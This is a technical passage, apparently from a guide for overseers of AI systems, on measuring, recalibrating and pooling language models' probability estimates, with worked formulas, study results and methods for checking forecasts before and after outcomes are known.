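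*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three methods on a closed model, GPT-4.1-mini, using 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated probabilities and 0.19 for P(True). But if an overseer accepted answers one at a time, from highest score to lowest, the error rate among accepted answers would average 0.30 over the process with stated probabilities and 0.44 with agreement. With 50 questions, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so neither result is conclusive. On competition mathematics, the evaluation program could read a stated probability for only 3 of 50 problems.

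### Why the rankings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from measuring calibration with ECE. ECE compares a score with the model's accuracy, so a change in accuracy can change which method has the lower ECE even when the scores stay the same. Suppose a model always states 0.95 and its token probabilities are always 0.75. If it gets 90% of the questions right, the ECE is 0.05 for the stated probability and 0.15 for the token probability. If it gets 60% right, the stated probability's ECE rises to 0.35, while the token probability's is still 0.15. Kim and Kang saw a similar reversal when they moved the same answers between prompts. Token scores read after the original prompt were better calibrated than those read after the bare question in 8 of the 10 cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the cases where it was below 50%.

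The task matters because the methods detect different mistakes. Agreement is informative when a model's errors scatter, and a stated probability when the model can recognize that it is on weak ground. In Del and colleagues' tests, two samples were enough for agreement to reach an AUROC of 0.826 on competition mathematics, against 0.664 for a single stated probability. In chemistry the order was reversed, at 0.674 and 0.780. One plausible reason is that the answer to a competition problem can be almost any whole number up to 999, so two failed attempts seldom match, while the chemistry questions are multiple choice. (The competition set has only 60 problems, so its figures are rough.)

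Access and budget determine which methods an analyst can use. Stated probabilities and agreement both need only the model's text output, but which one does better can depend on how many model calls each is allowed. Del and colleagues' agreement scores from eight samples beat a single stated probability in all three subject areas, but lost in all three to the average of the stated probabilities from the same eight samples.

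Reasoning further favors stated probabilities over agreement. When Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with matched token budgets, agreement performed markedly worse at high effort, while stated probabilities did not. This may be because a model that has already tried and rejected several solutions within one chain of reasoning varies less between samples. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models don't reason in this way, so agreement's better results in the audit and the failure of stated probabilities in the automation study are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

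The arithmetic of calibration and resolution is the same for any model, but the ranking of the methods on small models doesn't carry over so easily to others. An overseer has to measure again which method has the most resolution for each model and task, and none of these studies includes the leading closed models of late 2026. The comparison can use past cases and whichever methods the provider allows. It should include a few hundred cases, because the Brier scores of agreement and stated confidence in the audit differed by 0.025, and in the earlier example of two forecasters, 100 questions were barely enough to distinguish a gap of that size from luck.

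## Correcting and combining probabilities

The overseer can use the same past cases to identify the method with the most resolution and to recalibrate its scores. The overseer can then combine the recalibrated scores with repeated runs, other models or any other source of new information.

### Fitting a map on known answers

The overseer first collects a random sample of past cases from the setting where the probabilities will be used, with the same model, prompt, sampling settings and kind of work, and marks each answer right or wrong. If staff mark only the answers that look wrong to them, the corrected probabilities will be too low.

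With 300 marked cases, the overseer might fit the correction function on 200 and test it on the other 100, keeping cases about the same document or event in the same group. The overseer then compares the Brier scores of the corrected probabilities, the raw ones and a constant forecast of the base rate. If the corrected probabilities score best, the overseer can refit the function on all 300 cases before using it.

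Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of mathematics problems and found that 50 marked answers were enough to improve calibration substantially. The hardest set needed the fewest answers, because fitting a map to correct overconfidence requires examples of confident mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of the hard problems right and 82% of a standard grade-school set, so 50 random answers would include about 32 mistakes on the hard set and 9 on the standard one. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they would include two or three. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling extra mistakes. An overseer who does this has to give the mistakes less weight when fitting the map, or the map will overestimate how often the model is wrong.

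### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

The two simplest maps work on log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at a probability of 0.5, fall without limit as the probability approaches 0, and rise without limit as it approaches 1.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for all its options by one number, $T$, before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no probability this amounts to

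$$\text{logit}(p') = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}$$

Temperature scaling uses the same arithmetic as the sampling temperature, but the analyst picks the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on the marked cases. A $T$ above 1 pulls yes-or-no probabilities towards 0.5. The method needs little data because it fits only one number, but it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged even if only 30% of the answers given that probability are right.

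Platt scaling adds an intercept:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a \, \text{logit}(p) + b$$

With $a = 0.94$ and $b = -0.58$, this correction turns forecaster B's 0.95 and 0.65 into the correct 0.90 and 0.50, which no temperature can do. Any logistic regression program can fit it. It fails when the true relation doesn't follow this smooth curve. The analyst must also cap any stated 0% or 100% first, because their log-odds are infinite.

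Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. Among all maps that satisfy this condition, it finds the one with the best Brier score on the marked cases. The method, called pool adjacent violators, goes through the scores from lowest to highest and merges neighbours whose success rates are in the wrong order:

| Stated probability | Right | Success rate | After pooling |
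|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The answers at 70% were correct more often than those at 80%, so the map assigns both levels their combined rate, 12 out of 20. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of Murphy's decomposition that uses this map to recalibrate the forecasts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose groups.

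Isotonic regression fits chance patterns when there are few cases. If all ten answers at 90% had been right, the map would have turned 90% into 100%, and one later wrong answer at 90% would have made the logarithmic score infinite. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids infinite scores by limiting the output to between 1% and 99%.

Studies disagree about which map is best. In Ma and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most. For Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens on the hard problems, it cut ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.091. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found Platt scaling consistently better than both. Platt scaling is a reasonable default with a few hundred cases or fewer. Isotonic regression is worth trying with more cases, or if the reliability diagram has a bend that Platt scaling can't fit.

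Raw scores that are already well calibrated are sometimes better left uncorrected. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, isotonic regression cut the ECE of one model's stated probabilities from 0.380 to 0.014 on one set of questions, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.019 on another.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope $a$, are strictly increasing, so they preserve the ranking of answers by score. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it can't change. Resolution can't change either, because the same answers are still grouped together by score and each group's success rate is the same. Only the reliability term of the Brier score can improve.

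*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt maps to stated probabilities for 22 combinations of model and task. The slope was positive every time, so an overseer who accepted the top half of the answers would have accepted the same ones with or without the correction. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, and usually means that the score carries almost no information or that there are too few cases.

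Isotonic regression is a partial exception because merging levels creates ties. On the 40 answers in the table, AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.70 because a tie replaces an incorrect ordering. On new answers, the tie could just as well hide a real difference.

A large drop in ECE can therefore mean very little. Qwen3-8B, one of the models Ma and colleagues tested, got 81% of the hard problems right. Its answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.190, exactly its error rate, so nearly every score must have been close to 1. Isotonic regression cut the ECE to 0.034, but replacing every score with 0.81 would have done about as well.

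### Maps that use more than the score

A map can improve the ranking if it also uses information that the score doesn't contain. Suppose a model states 90% for each of 100 arithmetic answers and 100 legal citations, and 95 of the arithmetic answers and 60 of the citations are right. A map that uses only the stated probability must give all 200 the same value, 0.775, so its AUROC is 0.5. A map that also uses the topic gives the arithmetic answers 0.95 and the citations 0.60, which raises AUROC to 0.75. The improvement comes entirely from the topic, as with the earlier lookup table.

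*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) applies this idea to code by fitting a separate Platt map for each cluster of similar cases. Other signals can enter through a logistic regression. *Pinocchio* combines the stated probability with the length of the response. To combine it with sampling agreement, the overseer would fit

$$\text{logit}(p') = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(s) + \beta_2 \, g$$

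where $s$ is the stated probability and $g$ is the share of samples that match the answer. If the fitted values were $-1.5$, 0.6 and 2.5, a stated 90% would become 0.91 when every sample agreed and 0.69 when only 40% did. Del and colleagues' plain average of the two signals needs no fitting and already ranked answers better than agreement alone. The regression can improve on it when one signal deserves more weight, but it needs more marked cases than a map with one input.

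A model's written reasoning can also help correct its forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to revise forecasts from a system that uses GPT-5.1 and searches the news. The small model improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given several related questions with their forecasts and the reasoning behind them, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning.

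### Averaging repeated forecasts

The simplest combination is to ask the same model for a probability several times and average the numbers. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit with an exact identity. For $B$ forecasts $p_b$ with average $\bar{p}$ and an outcome $y$,

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(p_b - \bar{p})^2$$

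When forecasts are scored by squared error, the penalty for the average of several runs equals the runs' mean penalty minus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if two runs give 0.60 and 0.90 and the event happens, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, for a mean of 0.085. The penalty for their average forecast, 0.75, is 0.0625. Averaging therefore never does worse than the expected result of picking a run at random, and it gains nothing if all the runs agree.

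Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the gain from combining runs of a system in which language-model agents search the news and forecast independently. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and the median did equally well, at 0.1138. On a second set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, most of the improvement came from the first five runs. Yuan and colleagues got a larger gain from averaging ten runs, which lowered the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. Their trained model beat this plain average by a margin small enough to be chance.

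### Pushing a pooled forecast away from 0.5

An average can be too cautious even when every forecast in it is well calibrated. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters with completely separate evidence each arrive at 0.70. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84, but the average is still 0.70. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that random errors also pull averages towards 0.5, because a forecast near 1 has little room to err upwards.

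The usual remedy, called extremizing, multiplies the log-odds of the pooled forecast by a factor $d$. For a pooled forecast of 0.70 and a factor of 1.5,

$$\text{logit}(0.70) = 0.847, \qquad 1.5 \times 0.847 = 1.271, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.271}} = 0.78$$

This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1.5 and no intercept. The slope is a compromise between 2, which is right if the two forecasters in the example have entirely separate evidence, and 1, which is right if they have read the same things. If the true chance is 0.84, raising the forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 cuts the avoidable part of the expected Brier penalty from 0.021 to 0.004. If the forecasters share all their evidence and the true chance is 0.70, the same change adds 0.0065 to the penalty. It adds more if they share an error and the true chance is below 0.70.

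Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that works tolerably well when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Under certain conditions on that evidence, their factor approaches $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Their result concerns moving a plain average away from the prior, the estimate before anyone has seen evidence, and says nothing about 0.5 as such. The difference matters for rare events. If an event has a base rate of 10% and the pooled forecast is 0.30, the evidence points upwards. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.22. Measuring the log-odds from the base rate instead,

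$$\text{logit}(p') = \text{logit}(\pi) + d\,[\text{logit}(\bar{p}) - \text{logit}(\pi)]$$

with $\pi = 0.10$, raises it to 0.46.

Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of forecasts by $\sqrt{3}$, which moves them away from 0.5. They observed that language models hedge, for example by forecasting 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, and they suspect that post-training on human preferences causes this. The table shows the Brier scores on one round of a forecasting benchmark.

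| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, factor fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, Platt map fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Average, Platt map fitted on another benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Average, isotonic map fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Average, isotonic map fitted on another benchmark | 0.1134 |

The fixed factor improved the average by 5.6% without any fitting. A year later, Yuan and colleagues, some of them from the same laboratory, applied it to their GPT-5.1 system on questions from mid-2026, and it worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The newer system may hedge less, or the questions may have been harder to predict. Either way, an overseer should test a factor on recent forecasts before adopting it.

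### Pooling different models

Pooling forecasts helps most when they draw on different evidence. On the prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had a score of 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

Different language models often make much more similar errors than human forecasters do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated experts, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the forecasts of seven models for 104 football matches correlated at 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the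 typical model. Moving such an average closer to 0 or 1 would treat seven nearly identical forecasts as if they were independent.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

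An overseer with past outcomes can learn how much weight to give each model. A linear pool adds up the models' weighted probabilities, while a log-odds pool adds up their weighted log-odds. In a log-odds pool, giving two models weights of 0.75 each is equivalent to averaging their log-odds and multiplying by 1.5. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, fitted both kinds of pool to 1,121 pairs drawn from 70 language-model forecasters. The learned linear pool did at least as well as both of its members in 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for a simple average, and going from two members to five improved results little. These figures may overstate the benefit of learned weights, because the random split could put related subquestions in both the fitting and test sets.

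A less accurate model can improve a combined forecast more than a more accurate one if its forecasts differ more from the others. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four different models. Removing Grok 4 worsened its performance the most, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models.

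In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), fifteen models without internet access gave probabilities for 94 events that happened after their training data ended. The simple average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and averaging in log-odds did even worse. A logistic regression that combined the models' probabilities, fitted on 160 older questions, scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unusual than to accurate ones, and nine of the fifteen weights were negative. The regression did much better than the simple average but only slightly better than always saying 50%, and weights for 15 models fitted on 160 questions are unlikely to be stable.

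### A new task, prompt or model

A map is fitted to one model, one kind of task and one prompt. Kim and Kang's maps failed when only the text before the answer changed. Ma and colleagues fitted maps to answer-token probabilities in one setting, then applied them to different questions or a different model. The table shows the change in ECE compared with no correction, so a positive number means the map made calibration worse.

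| Map fitted on | Used on | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard problems | Llama, hard problems | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, hard | Llama, standard | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, standard | Qwen, hard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, hard | Qwen, standard | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, standard | Qwen, standard | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, standard | Llama, standard | +0.458 | +0.658 |
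| Llama, hard | Qwen, hard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, hard | Llama, hard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Much of the pattern follows from success rates. A map fitted on standard problems lowers Llama's near-certain scores towards 0.82, which is still far too high for the hard problems but better than no correction. A map fitted on hard problems lowers those scores towards 0.35, which is much too low for the standard problems.

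The worst case arose instead because Qwen's temperature was too high for Llama. Qwen's scores were so extreme that they needed a temperature of 3.9, while Llama's needed 1.8. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama spread most of the probability over the rest of the vocabulary and raised the ECE from about 0.17 to about 0.82. Llama was right on 82% of these problems, so the higher temperature must have pushed nearly every score close to 0.

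The AIA Forecaster's maps transferred better, but they still lost much of their benefit. A Platt map fitted on a different benchmark gave about half the improvement of one fitted on the same benchmark. For the isotonic map, the fraction was about a seventh.

If only the success rate has changed, the overseer can correct the map without refitting all of it. As long as right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, adding

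$$\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

to the corrected log-odds is enough, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new success rates. If the rate drops from 0.82 to 0.35, a corrected probability of 0.80 becomes 0.32. About 100 marked answers give the new rate to within 10 percentage points. A new model will usually change the distributions too, so it needs a new map.

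### When to refit

When to refit the map depends more on what has changed than on how much time has passed. The overseer should test the map again, and normally refit it, before relying on a new model version, an edited prompt, different sampling or reasoning settings, new tools or a new kind of work. Between such changes, it is reasonable to check the map after every 100 to 200 newly marked cases.

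The most useful check compares the average corrected probability with the share of answers that turned out right. At a success rate of 80%, the share among 100 answers has a standard error of 0.04, so a gap of more than 0.08 is unlikely to be chance. With 400 answers, the same is true of a gap of more than 0.04. The overseer should also compare the Brier score over time with the score from always predicting the base rate, to catch a loss of resolution.

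Some warning signs appear before any outcomes are known. If the share of answers with a raw score above 0.95 jumps from 40% to 60%, either the work has become easier or the model has become more confident without reason, and only graded answers can show which. A rise in missing or unreadable numbers is also worth investigating.

These checks need graded answers at every level of probability. An overseer who reviews only doubtful answers won't notice if the confident ones get worse, so the overseer should also review a small random sample of accepted answers. The log should record the model version, the prompt, and both the raw and corrected scores, because a new correction map has to be fitted to the raw scores.

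## Testing probabilities when the answer is not yet known

Every score and correction map described so far requires cases with known outcomes. An overseer may have none, for example when a model estimates the chance that a supplier will fail next year. The overseer can record the probability and score it once the outcome is known. The overseer can also test immediately whether the model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other, and whether its choices are consistent with the probabilities it states.

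### Scoring forecasts after the event

The overseer can test forecasts by logging each probability before anyone knows the outcome, then waiting to score it. A question that passes the clarity test will eventually resolve to 0 or 1. The earlier question about a code change resolves on day 30, so a company that makes ten such changes a week would have 300 scored forecasts after about eight months.

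Researchers often avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* used 3,000 yes-or-no questions that the prediction market Polymarket had already settled. Six models received only the question, with no search tool or market price.

For events that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. These were 11% to 15% lower than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 0.210, which was not distinguishable from the base-rate score, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.234, clearly worse than the base rate. Upgrading from one Claude model to another didn't improve the scores, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

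The study divides the questions by date, because a model may have read about the earlier outcomes in training. For Opus, Murphy's decomposition gives:

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.193 |

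Opus had a better (lower) Brier score on the later events, even though it was worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Its lower resolution added 0.014 to the score, but better calibration subtracted 0.011. Lower uncertainty, which depends only on the mix of questions, subtracted another 0.018. Opus improved on the base rate's score by 0.026 on the earlier events and 0.022 on the later ones, so its later forecasts were slightly less useful.

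Memory may explain some of the lost resolution. The Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on lightly traded ones for the earlier events, but worse on heavily traded markets for the later events, as expected if training had covered the prominent earlier outcomes. But the models can't have recalled most of the earlier outcomes, or their scores would have been far below 0.2.

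The dividing date suits some models better than others. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 questions after the dividing date had resolved by then. For Opus 4.6, only 51 questions had resolved within the period its training data cover. The base rate is also an easy reference to beat, because it is a single figure for all kinds of question.

### Forecasters that can search

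A model that sees only the question can't do the research a human forecaster would. Forecasting systems search the news, split a question into parts and combine several forecasts. By late 2026, the best of these systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms,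 which often concern one-off events.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a fixed human baseline can't show whether systems that keep improving have matched human forecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

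ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price for each platform question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against that price. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where a constant 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. An overseer's own questions seldom have a market price, so an entry's score on the platform questions may overstate how well it would do on the overseer's questions.

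The forecasting platform Metaculus runs live tournaments in which the bots can't see the professional forecasters' predictions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so a deficit of 0.26 corresponds to a probability about 0.3% lower in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' deficit was 20.03, or about 18% lower. The choice of system still matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

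Results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that compete.

These results are for questions like those on forecasting platforms. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems, and lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. Many oversight questions are conditional. For instance, the code-change question is about what will happen if the change goes live, and nobody learns the answer if the overseer blocks it.

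### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A backtest measures forecasting ability only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through inputs, such as search results, from leakage through the model's weights, which happens when the training data included the outcome. Cleaning the inputs does not prevent leakage through the weights.

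*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily search results leak information about later events. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Web pages change without getting a new date, and their sidebars show current news. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fixed archive of dated articles prevents leaks from changed pages, but preventing leaks from ranking also requires a search method that doesn't use later knowledge.

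Training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answer to a question about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was that it had no record of one. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. It is safest to use only events from after the model's release. Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff is a weaker safeguard.

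*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a direct test for remembered outcomes. The tester gives the model a date and no other evidence, then asks about something it could know only from later text. Accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that the model remembers the outcomes. If inflation rose in most of the quarters tested, for example, a model that always answers "rose" will score above 50% without remembering any of them.

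The choice of questions can reveal the answers even to a model that has no information about the outcomes. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on an already resolved question from 2021, which asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and at least 10% in another could be inferred this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which the researcher could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

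Live forecasts avoid these problems, but leaderboards based on them can still mislead. If many questions depend on one election, a model can answer them all as if one side were sure to win. If the election is a toss-up, that model is much more likely to finish first than a calibrated one. The top-ranked model may therefore have been lucky rather than well calibrated, so an overseer who selects models by rank should check that the questions depend on many separate events.

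### Probabilities that have to fit together

Probabilities for related questions constrain each other, so an overseer can test them before any outcome is known. The simplest check uses an event $A$ and its complement, "not $A$", exactly one of which will happen:

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

Suppose a model gives 0.70 to an event and 0.45 to its negation. A bettor who uses these probabilities as prices should be willing to pay 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. The two bets cost 1.15 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor loses 0.15 whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, an opponent could profit by buying both bets from the bettor. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and probabilities that don't allow one are called coherent.

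A conjunction, "$A$ and $B$", can't be more likely than either of its parts. It also can't be less likely than $P(A) + P(B) - 1$, because two events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 must overlap at least half the time. A conditional probability has to satisfy

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a code change contains a fault, a 40% chance that such a fault would stop customers from paying, and an 8% chance of both. The 8% passes the conjunction check, since it is below 10%, but the conditional check requires 4%.

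The overseer should ask each question in a separate call. Otherwise, the model could calculate the probability of the negation by subtracting its first answer from 1. Answers to the same question also vary between calls, so the overseer should compare any mismatch with that variation before treating it as a contradiction.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured incoherence as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model in a market with logarithmic scoring. For a pair of complements the profit is

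$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1 - P(\text{not } A))} + \sqrt{(1 - P(A))\,P(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

The pair 0.70 and 0.45 gives a value of 0.024 on this measure. Paleka and colleagues counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about the value for 0.50 and 0.60. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, so the pair 0.89 and 0.01 gives 0.057, even though it misses a total of 1 by 0.10, just as 0.50 and 0.60 do. With the 0.01 threshold, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the complement check on more than half of the pairs.

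### Whether coherence predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's incoherence and its Brier score, so a positive number means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate. The last row replaces incoherence with the error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

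| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only a little better than a general knowledge test did. Some of the correlation between coherence and accuracy probably arises because stronger models are better at both. The conditional check did much better on both sets of questions, but its exact figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

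One reason may be that the conditional check is harder for an uninformed forecaster to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the complement and conjunction checks but fails the conditional check, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5. The complement check has probably also become less informative since 2024. De Neufville writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%.

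Making forecasts coherent is a poor way to make them accurate. In the betting example, lowering 0.70 to 0.625 and 0.45 to 0.375 removes the contradiction and reduces the sum of the two Brier penalties by 0.011, whether or not the event happens. But only the sum is guaranteed to fall. If the event happens, the penalty on the first question rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Paleka and colleagues built a similar correction for GPT-4o mini. It made the forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy.

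Yuan and colleagues' small model improved related forecasts, but mainly when it was given the reasoning behind them. This suggests that the reasoning contributed more to the improvement than the logical constraints did.

A coherent forecaster can still be wrong because coherence restricts only how probabilities relate to each other. Giving 0.70 to rain and 0.30 to no rain is coherent, and it would still be coherent with the two numbers swapped. A model that has learned a false account of how a supplier's finances work can derive hundreds of consistent probabilities from it. A failed coherence check therefore gives an overseer reason to distrust at least one of the probabilities involved, but a pass is much weaker evidence that they are accurate.

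### Reference bets

A person's choices can reveal a probability without anyone asking for a number. In a reference bet, the person chooses between winning $100 if an event happens and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is orange. Someone who prefers the urn when 40% of its balls are orange, but prefers the event when 30% are, has a probability for the event between 0.30 and 0.40. Because the prize is the same either way, it doesn't matter how much the person values money or dislikes risk. The probability wheel from decision analysis works the same way, except that the person wins if the wheel lands on its orange sector.

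An overseer can put the same choices to a model, each in a fresh call. The overseer starts with an urn that is half orange and halves the remaining range after each choice. If the model chooses consistently, seven choices locate the probability to within 1 percentage point. Swapping the order of the two options shows whether the model simply favours whichever comes first.

A reference bet can't give a model the incentive it gives a person, because no real prize depends on the model's choice. The bet is best treated as a second measurement of the model's probability. If a model states a probability of 0.80 for an event but would rather bet on drawing an orange ball from an urn that is 60% orange than on the event, the overseer has two conflicting estimates and no reason yet to trust either.

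### Decisions with known payoffs

Decisions with unequal costs can also show whether a model acts on the probability it states. Suppose that acting without need costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ (a false positive) and that failing to act when the event occurs costs $c_{\text{FN}}$ (a false negative). At probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$ and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$. The two are equal at

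$$p^{\star} = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

so a model should act whenever its probability is above $p^{\star}$.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule on six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using 200 short cases written from 20 public data sets. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should intervene if it puts the chance of dropping out above 0.091.

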